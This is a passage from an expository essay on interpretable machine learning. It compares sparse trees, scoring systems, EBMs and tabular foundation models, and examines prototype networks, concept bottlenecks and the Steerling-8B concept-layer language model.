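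CART can go badly wrong because it chooses each split by its immediate benefit. Suppose a machine fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the state of one valve doesn't help predict failure, so CART would start with an irrelevant sensor if its readings happened to match the failures 55 per cent of the time. A tree that splits on both valves has four leaves and makes no mistakes.

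Newer programs such as GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) score the whole tree at once, much as CORELS scores a rule list, but with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each leaf instead of each rule. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the valve tree scores 0.04, and a tree that always gives the same answer scores 0.51. The penalty also makes the search manageable. Once the program has found a tree that scores 0.20, it can skip every tree with 20 or more leaves, because their penalty alone is at least 0.20.

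Rudin writes that such programs find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. In the tests in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, however, methods that optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train than standard ones. Finding every near-optimal tree is harder still. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports that this requires immense memory and time, and offers a much faster approximation that regularly recovers almost all of these trees.

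### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear model with a few features and small whole-number weights, so people can apply it with pencil and paper. Here is a made-up one for the risk that a borrower defaults:

| If the applicant... | Points |
|---|---|
| missed a payment in the past year | 2 |
| owes more than half her yearly income | 2 |
| has been in her job for less than two years | 1 |
| has had a bank account for more than ten years | −1 |

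| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The second table comes from the formula $1/(1+e^{3-s})$, where $s$ is the total. An applicant who has never missed a payment, owes more than half her income, started her job last year and opened her account 12 years ago has a total of $0+2+1-1=2$ and a risk of 27 per cent. If she reduced her debt to less than half her income, her total would be 0 and her risk 5 per cent.

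Choosing the points in a scoring system is hard. If each of 20 features can be given any whole number of points from −5 to 5, there are $11^{20}$ possible systems, or about 670 billion billion. Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model is quick but can reduce accuracy. Weights of 2.4, 0.4 and 0.4 become 2, 0 and 0, which drops two features that could together have moved the total by 0.8. Rudin claims that scoring systems are as accurate as black boxes in many applications if developers optimise them properly.

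### Additive models

A generalised additive model gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight. This allows the risk of reoffending to fall with age and then level off, which a linear model cannot represent. The best-known modern version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe the EBM as a sum of curves, one for each feature, plus terms for selected pairs of features:

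$$g\big(\mathbb E[y]\big)=c+\sum_{k} h_k(x_k)+\sum_{(k,m)} h_{km}(x_k,x_m)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $h_k$ is the curve for feature $k$, and $h_{km}$ is the term for a pair. For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ usually converts the probability into log-odds. The training program cycles through the features many times. For each feature, it fits a very small tree to the remaining errors and adds the result to that feature's curve. It also detects pairs of features that matter jointly and averages several models trained on different samples of the data. The finished curves are lookup tables, so a prediction is a sum of table entries.

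Pair terms matter for the earlier credit score because it adds 40 points only for applicants with both high income and low debt. The best additive model without a pair term gives the four kinds of applicant 0, 40, 30 and 70 points, but their true scores are 10, 30, 20 and 80. Adding a single pair term removes all four errors.

An EBM with 30 features has 30 curves, plus a grid for each pair of features it includes. As with the 5,000-node tree, a reader can follow one applicant's case but not the whole model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* accordingly classes EBMs as decomposable and small decision trees as simulatable, in Lipton's terms.

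### Comparisons on tables of data

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which asked entrants to predict whether borrowers would repay home-equity loans and to explain the predictions. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead of a black box with an explanation added, and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque models they had tried. This result is expected under the noise argument, since Semenova and colleagues count the FICO data among their noisier data sets. When they added more noise, the predictions of good models varied about as much as before, which they attribute to the noise already in the data.

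The documentation of InterpretML, the software package that includes the EBM, reports other favourable figures, which Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce. The figures are for AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. XGBoost, a popular opaque method, adds up many trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before.

| Data set | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
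|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM matched or beat XGBoost on all three data sets, though its developers published the comparison. When Liyanage and Thayasivam retrained the EBM on the heart data, it scored 0.887, below the table's figure for logistic regression. Differences of about 0.01 on that data set therefore mean little.

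Results for simpler models are more mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) compares XGBoost with logistic regression and decision trees on seven data sets, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. On two of the data sets, the better of the two readable models came within 0.015 of XGBoost (for example, 0.735 against 0.750). On another, the better readable model was far behind, at 0.448 against 0.638. Rudin could object that logistic regression and ordinary trees are the weak kinds of simple model.

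*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests stronger kinds of interpretable model on 216 data sets, but compares them only with one another. EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) did best at predicting numbers, and linear models did worst. In yes-or-no classification, the EBM had a slight lead, but the results of most methods overlapped. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest looking for such overlap as a sign of a large Rashomon set.

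The broadest comparison with opaque methods is *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark of 51 data sets that its maintainers keep updating. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system that chess players use. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means that a method should win on 91 per cent of data sets. TabArena also reports by what percentage the best method on each data set would reduce a given method's error, averaged over all the data sets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, a report by a company on its own model, reproduce the full table of 99 entries as it stood in autumn 2026. It includes no scoring systems or single decision trees. These rows bear on the question:

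| Method | Type | Elo | Possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | Additive | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | Boosted trees | 1,209 | 20.8% |
| Random forest, default settings | Many trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
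| Linear, tuned and combined | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

"Combined" means that the entry averages several versions of the method. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, mostly artificial. It takes the labelled rows of a new table and the row to predict as input, and needs no further training. Its prediction for one loan applicant therefore depends on every row the bank supplied as well as on the network's weights, which makes the model at least as opaque as boosted trees.

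The ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71 per cent of data sets and that Kumo-Tabular would beat it on 98 per cent. But as *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes, Elo weights every data set equally and ignores the size of the errors, so a high rating can come from many small wins. As a rough guide to the size of the differences, the averages in the last column put LightGBM's error about 4 per cent below the EBM's and Kumo-Tabular's about 17 per cent below. If the error is one minus AUROC and the EBM's AUROC is 0.900, LightGBM's would be about 0.904 and Kumo-Tabular's about 0.917.

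The gap is recent. On TabArena's June 2025 leaderboard, LightGBM was 37 points behind the leader and ahead of the foundation model TabPFNv2. Foundation models also lead on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes tests on groups or time periods outside the training data, which is closer to how a lender uses a model. On its 98 classification data sets, Kumo-Tabular led LightGBM by 262 points.

Rudin wrote in 2025 that very sparse models do about as well as complicated ones on most noisy tabular data, and that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they cannot. TabArena's averages refute the broader claim that opaque models have no advantage on tabular data, but they do not settle Rudin's claim, because they use percentage reductions in error, which give most weight to clean data. Raising AUROC from 0.980 to 0.984 cuts the error (1 − AUROC) by 20 per cent, while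 the same increase from 0.700 cuts it by just over 1 per cent. A fair test would be a leaderboard of only noisy data sets that included optimised sparse trees and scoring systems.

Foundation models may also help build readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that takes a table as input and outputs the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The network is opaque, but a bank could publish the curves and use only those to score applicants.

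### Hybrid models

A developer who finds that a readable model loses too much accuracy can use it for some cases and an opaque model for the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, call the share of cases that the readable part decides the model's transparency. They give an example from the Broward County data that ProPublica compiled. In plain words, it runs:

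1. If the person is 30 or older with no prior crimes, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 24 to 30 with more than five, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person is 30 or older with one to three, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

The random forest makes the prediction for every defendant under 24. It also makes nearly all the predictions of reoffending, because the only rule that predicts reoffending applies to people in their twenties with long records. Defendants predicted to reoffend have the most reason to contest the prediction, but they are the least likely to get one from a readable rule.

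Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure such inequality as the largest difference between groups in the share of people whose cases the readable part decides. Across four methods and three data sets, they found substantial differences when both parts were in regular use. Some of the routing was also arbitrary, because equally accurate hybrids sent the same person to different parts. Adding a limit on the difference between groups reduced it significantly, with little effect on accuracy.

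### Images, sound and text

Rudin does not extend her claim to images or language, where complex neural networks dominate. She calls these problems non-noisy. If a photograph contains a chair, the right label is always "chair", so the noise argument gives no reason to expect a simple model to do as well.

Images and sound recordings are also difficult because their individual features mean nothing on their own. Income and number of prior offences are meaningful by themselves, but the brightness of one pixel or a single audio sample is not. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes nearly every feature but not what the picture shows. A scoring system that gave points for bright pixels would be inaccurate, and nobody could make sense of its scores.

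Some image tasks do have noisy outcomes, such as predicting from a scan whether a patient will develop cancer within five years. Noise might allow a smaller neural network to match a larger one's accuracy, but the smaller network would be simpler only in the mathematical sense, and people still could not understand it. The guarantee that an accurate simple model exists also requires that simple models can approximate complex ones, and no short list of rules about pixels approximates a good image network.

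### Many good models and one explanation

A bank that uses a scoring system can tell a refused applicant exactly why it refused her. But if thousands of scoring systems fit the data equally well, some of them might have approved her. The explanation accurately describes the bank's model, but the bank may have no good reason for using that model rather than another.

Noise tends to make this problem worse. Semenova and colleagues define pattern diversity as the average share of cases on which two different sets of predictions from the Rashomon set disagree. If a share $a_i$ of these sets of predictions is right about case $i$, the diversity is

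$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i(1-a_i)\ \le\ 2(\hat L+\theta)(1-\hat L-\theta)+2\theta$$

where $\hat L$ is the best model's error. With a margin of 0.01, the ceiling is about 8 per cent if the best model is wrong on 2 per cent of cases, and about 45 per cent if it is wrong on 30 per cent. Actual disagreement can be much lower than the ceiling, but it rose with added noise in most of their 12 data sets. The noise that lets a readable model compete with an opaque one also makes it harder to justify any particular readable model.

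The same problem affects claims about which features matter. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and sex was its fourth most important feature. They then trained another with a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women. Sex fell to tenth place, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.93. Other features correlated with sex may have taken over part of its role. The first ranking therefore described one model among many, rather than a fact about incomes. In the interview with Scallan, Rudin recommends checking which features are important in all the good models, which in some, and which in none.

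Multiplicity also gives developers a choice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes methods that search the Rashomon set for less discriminatory models, though listing the whole set is generally infeasible. For sparse trees, approximations like the one by Heile and colleagues make such a list feasible. A bank with such a list could tell a refused applicant what share of the good trees would also have refused her. A share of 99 per cent would mean that the choice of tree had little to do with her refusal, while 52 per cent would give her a strong reason to ask for a person to review her application.

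## Neural networks built to be interpretable

Scoring systems and short trees do not work on photographs or prose. For such data, some researchers redesign neural networks so that part of the computation runs through quantities people can read. Gao and colleagues, who survey language models of this kind, call a design intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. A probe does not qualify, because the network would run identically without it. A design can meet this condition even if most of its computation is unreadable.

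### Prototype networks

In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a photograph by its likeness to parts of training photographs. On a task with 200 species of bird, it works as follows:

1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a small grid and describes each cell with a list of numbers.
2. The model stores ten prototypes per species, each a list of the same kind. During training, one penalty draws cells of cardinal photographs towards the cardinal prototypes, and another drives them away from those of other species.
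3. At intervals, the training program replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training photograph of its species, so that people can look at the matching piece of the picture.
4. For a new photograph, the model finds the cell closest to each prototype and converts the distance $d$ into a similarity, $s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant.
5. The score for each species is a weighted sum of the similarities.

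A cell at a squared distance of 0.5 from a prototype scores 1.10, and one at a squared distance of 4 scores 0.22. A person can check the sum and see which training pictures contributed most. Chen and colleagues reported that adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same image networks without them.

The known failure is in step 4, where two patches can be close in the network's internal numbers without looking alike to a person. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that crafted noise, or even ordinary JPEG compression, could make the network match parts of a picture in ways that made no sense to people. The similarities the model displays are faithful, because it does add them up. But a reader who concludes that the network identified the bird by its red crest may still be wrong, because it could have matched the texture or the brightness.

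### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck first predicts concepts that people have named and then computes its answer from those predictions. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2020. To grade arthritis from an X-ray of a knee, for example, one network estimates features that radiologists already use, such as the narrowing of the joint, and a second, simpler function turns the estimates into a grade. Developers need training cases with labels for the concepts $c_i$ as well as the answers $y_i$, and minimise two losses:

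$$\min_{\phi,\psi}\ \sum_i L_{\text{task}}\big(\psi(\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}\big(\phi(x_i),\,c_i\big)$$

Here $\phi$ predicts the concepts from the input $x_i$, $\psi$ predicts the answer from the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the concept labels get in training. A doctor who disagrees with one predicted concept can correct it and see how the grade changes.

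The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On knee X-rays, Koh's bottlenecks did slightly better than an ordinary network. On bird photographs, the ordinary network misidentified about 18 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a bottleneck trained on both losses together and 24 per cent for one whose two parts were trained separately.

Training both parts together can cause leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name does not cover. Suppose a bank's bottleneck includes the concept "steady job". The network outputs 0.90 for people with steady jobs in the small town from the earlier example and 0.96 for people with steady jobs elsewhere. Both outputs count as "yes", and the usual concept loss ($-\ln$ of the output) differs by only about 0.06. If the town has 3 per cent of the applicants, this raises the average loss by at most 0.002. The second part of the model could then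 approve only people who score above 0.93, so that everyone in the town is refused and the bank's letter wrongly gives their jobs as the reason.

In separate training, the prediction loss does not influence the concepts, so it cannot encourage leakage. Separate training also produced the least accurate bird classifier, so some of joint training's advantage may come from leaked information.

Even without leakage, a strict bottleneck discards whatever the concept list omits. Hybrid bottlenecks add a side channel to carry information that no concept covers. Gao and colleagues classify hybrids as intrinsically interpretable, but say they give up some of the correspondence between explanation and computation to gain capability. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, require that fixing the concepts fixes the output, a stricter standard that a hybrid fails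 whenever its side channel can change the answer. They argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, and report that their own language models match opaque equivalents.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published a different approach, which doesn't require anyone to label concepts. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each internal unit then has few connections, so a person has fewer paths to trace.

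To explain a behaviour, the researchers removed parts of the model until only those needed for it were left. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The remaining circuit detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, copies that information to the end of the text and outputs the matching mark. Across a set of simple tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar performance.

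OpenAI estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also chose tasks simple enough to solve with a short algorithm, and most of what the models compute remains unexplained. Gao and colleagues classify this design as latent sparsity induction, in which training encourages a network to use few of its connections and researchers interpret the result afterwards.

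### Steerling-8B's library of concepts

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies a hybrid concept bottleneck to a language model with eight billion parameters. The developers needed concept labels for more than a trillion fragments of training text, far too many for people to write. Madsen and colleagues describe how they automated the work:

1. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model from the French company Mistral attached about 500 million free-form tags.
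2. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. The Mistral model rated the coherence of the clusters, and about 17,000 failed. It named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left a library of 33,732 concepts.
3. They trained a smaller network on 2.3 million of the tagged passages to assign concepts automatically, and ran it on 11 billion passages.

The labels fitted their passages less well at each stage. The Mistral model also rated this fit on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means moderately present and 2 means weakly or tangentially present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the library's concepts 3.50, and the automatic annotator's labels for new passages only 2.94. Madsen and colleagues counted a score of 2 as a success. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher on small samples, so the model's scores may have been too low.

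### The additive concept layer

In an ordinary language model, the transformer produces a list of numbers $h$ for each position in the text, and the output layer turns it into a score for every possible fragment. Steerling splits $h$ into three parts first:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$$

Each named concept has a strength between 0 and 1 and a vector that the model learned for it, and $\hat k$ is the sum of these vectors weighted by their strengths. The second part, $\hat u$, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model finds for itself. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums leave out. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score of a fragment $y$ splits in the same way, with $W_y$ as that fragment's list of output weights:

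$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

A score of 5 might consist of 2 points from named concepts, 2.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position, so a user can list every concept's contribution.

The decomposition is exact because of how the remainder is defined. If somebody replaced all the concept vectors with random ones, the named part might become −1 and the unnamed part 0.5, but the remainder would become 5.5 and the total would still be 5. Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the first equation also gives $\bar h=h$, so with the remainder present, the output layer receives exactly what it would have received without the concept layer. Exactness alone therefore does not show that the concepts do any work. The training has to ensure that, and it uses four losses:

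$$L=L_{\text{language}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{concept}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{rebuild}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{overlap}}$$

The language loss rewards predicting the text. The concept loss compares the named concepts with the annotator's labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model combines its strengths $k_t$ at the separate positions into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$$

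Strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 combine to give 0.93. The rebuild loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and the overlap loss penalises them for duplicating the named ones. Training also randomly drops the remainder, at a rate that rises from 10 to 30 per cent, so the model cannot rely on it entirely.

Guide Labs trained Steerling to fill in blanks instead of always predicting the next fragment of text, which gives attribution methods a meaningful way to represent a missing word. Steerling uses integrated gradients with the blank as the baseline, because blanks were common in its training and an all-zero input would be unfamiliar. However, integrated gradients also evaluates the model at blends of a blank and a word, which did not appear in training.

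### The scaling experiments

Madsen and colleagues trained models that predict the next token and models that fill in masked tokens, each with and without the concept layer, in sizes from ten million to five billion parameters. For each of several computing budgets $C$, they estimated the lowest loss any model size could reach, and fitted the results with a power law, $L^*(C)=aC^{\alpha}$. If the layer worsened the loss more at larger scales, $\alpha$ would be closer to zero for the models that have it.

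| Type of model | $\alpha$ without the layer | $\alpha$ with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next fragment | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Fills in blanks | −0.053 | −0.072 |

As the models grew, loss fell slightly faster with the layer than without it, so the experiments show no sign of a growing penalty. Madsen and colleagues describe the effect as a small, fixed offset. They also give a reason to discount the steeper slopes. The layer handicaps the smallest models, making up 89 per cent of the parameters in the ten-million-parameter model but only about 4 per cent of Steerling's. This handicap shrinks as models grow, which makes the loss fall faster.

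The fits are too uncertain to establish what happens at much larger scales. A second formula estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For next-fragment models, this loss is 1.86 without the layer and 1.19 with it. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the constrained model would eventually predict better, but the 90 per cent interval for the 1.19 estimate runs from about 0.5 to 1.6.

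The computing budgets for the models with the layer also span only a factor of about 30. The claimed range of three orders of magnitude depends on including Steerling, which used about 250 times as much computing as the largest of those models and has no counterpart of the same size without the layer. Extrapolating from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a good forecast for such a large extrapolation, but Steerling gave the right fragment about 10 per cent less probability, on a geometric average, than predicted.

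Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale, by four measures of their own. They highlight that Steerling's named and unnamed concepts overlapped less than forecast (1.55 against 2.16), but that forecast used only the amount of computing. Another fit, which treated model size and training text separately, explained 94 per cent of the variation among the small models instead of 75. It forecast an overlap of 0.62, far below the actual figure.

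The falling share of parameters depends on the library staying its present size, but Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million of them would add about 8.2 billion parameters and double the size of Steerling, unless the developers compressed the lists as they do for unnamed concepts.

### Comparison with other language models

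Madsen and colleagues write that Steerling scores within about 10 per cent of the average of comparable models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. The table gives average scores on their two sets of benchmarks, one for models trained only on text and one for versions trained further to follow instructions. Because the sets differ, scores in the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Model | Text training only | After instruction training |
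|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | n/a |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other models average 57.8 in the middle column, and Steerling is 11 per cent below that, as claimed. In the last column the others average 45.4, and Steerling is 26 per cent below. The larger gap is more relevant because people mostly use language models that can follow instructions. All the models in the table are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

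Neither column isolates the concept layer's effect on performance. Steerling was trained with less computation than its rivals, which would lower its scores even without the layer. Guide Labs also reports mistakes unrelated to interpretability. Late in training, the schedule hid up to 80 per cent of the text, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter from its peak before further training restored it. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. Separating these causes would require training the same model on the same text without the layer, and the original run took 320 processors about three weeks.

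In a smaller-scale experiment, the developers tried removing the remainder so that every prediction had to go through the named and unnamed concepts. They kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. Making the model interpretable therefore still reduces its capability, and the remainder hides part of that loss.

### How much of a prediction has a name

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction the concepts account for by comparing the sizes of the three terms in the score:

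$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

This measure was 0.876 for Steerling after text training and 0.893 after instruction training, so the remainder makes up about 11 to 12 per cent of the total size of the three terms. The measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it does not show how much of the score comes from the 33,732 concepts that a person could look up.

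To use an unnamed concept, researchers have to work out its meaning after training from the texts on which it is strong, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The difference is that Steerling was trained to compute with these concepts. Steerling still fails the standard of Barbiero and colleagues, because changes in the unnamed concepts or the remainder can change its output while every named concept stays the same.

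Leakage could make even the named share misleading. For most of the main training run, the developers replaced the model's estimates of the named concepts with the annotator's labels about half the time, which limits how much other information the estimates can carry. They phased this out in the later stages because no labels are available when people use the model. The overlap loss, which measures the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, then rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. Nobody can tell from that figure whether a concept called "consumer credit" also carries information about an applicant's town. Finding out would require testing that concept.

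### Turning a concept up

Before special training, raising a concept in the concept layer often failed to make the text express it, as it should if the layer is a working interface. When the developers added a concept's vector to the model's internal state, about a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active at any strength. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. Adding the vector scored 1.07 for expression and 0.97 for quality, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Prompting had the higher harmonic mean of the two scores, 1.16 to 1.02.

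The developers then trained the model to respond when they added a concept's vector, and to give more probability to words associated with that concept. The combined score for adding vectors rose to 1.15, about level with the earlier result for prompting. The concept layer had been on the path to the output before this training, so being on that path did not guarantee that people could control the text through it.

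### What the human study tested

The Mistral model tagged the text, named the concepts and judged the results, so Madsen and colleagues needed evidence from people that the names made sense. They sampled 100 concepts and, for each one, listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. The measure is

$$\text{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}$$

A word that makes up 1 per cent of the words in passages about fishing but 0.01 per cent of all words has a lift of 100. Nine people who saw only the word lists wrote their own names for the concepts and rated whether the words formed a recognisable idea. They rated 55 per cent of the lists they saw as recognisable, 27 per cent as borderline and 17 per cent as incoherent or noisy.

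Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing their source. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and human names 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the raters were not giving high scores to every name that sounded reasonable. Raters preferred Mistral's name to a human one in about 62 per cent of paired comparisons.

These results support the naming method, but they cover a tiny part of the library, and Madsen and colleagues say the results do not certify individual concepts. The raters also saw word lists instead of the passages, and may have lacked the expertise that some concepts needed. A more basic limitation is that the words came from the labelled training text, so the study tested whether "fishing" is a good name for a group of passages, not whether the concept inside Steerling responds to fishing. To test that, the developers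 had the Mistral model rate how well each concept's name matched the words the concept's vector favours most, and the average was 3.81 out of 5 after instruction training.

The study also did not test whether people could use the explanations to predict what Steerling would write or to catch its errors. Plausible explanations have often failed to help people with these tasks.

### The transformer beneath the concept layer

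The concept layer explains only the last step. It can show that "consumer credit" raised the score of the word "refused", but not why the transformer made that concept strong at that point. This design resembles the earlier loan formula, which adds two opaque scores. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers particular questions about an output, and that people cannot understand the model as a whole.

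The concepts may also be of the wrong kind for many questions. The library consists mostly of topics because the developers built it from descriptions of what passages were about. A letter that approves a loan and one that refuses it share nearly all their topics, so a list of topics does little to explain why the model chose one over the other. The developers suggest that future libraries could be adaptive and that users could define their own concepts.

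The survey by Gao and colleagues also covers families that make more of the model interpretable. Backpack language models give each word a fixed set of vectors for its possible senses and predict the next word from a weighted sum of them, though a transformer still chooses the weights. Mixture-of-experts models send each input to a few specialised modules, so people can see which modules processed it. Steerling combines concept alignment with representational decomposability, which means separating different kinds of information so that people can change one without disturbing the others. Its advantage over these designs is that most users would understand a concept's name more easily than a route through modules.

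No developer has built a frontier-scale model this way. Guide Labs argues that its scaling results make one feasible, and the layer adds few parameters, which is a reason to try. Before relying on the argument for a much larger model, a developer would want to compare two models of Steerling's size, one with the layer and one without, and to measure separately how much the named concepts contribute to the predictions.
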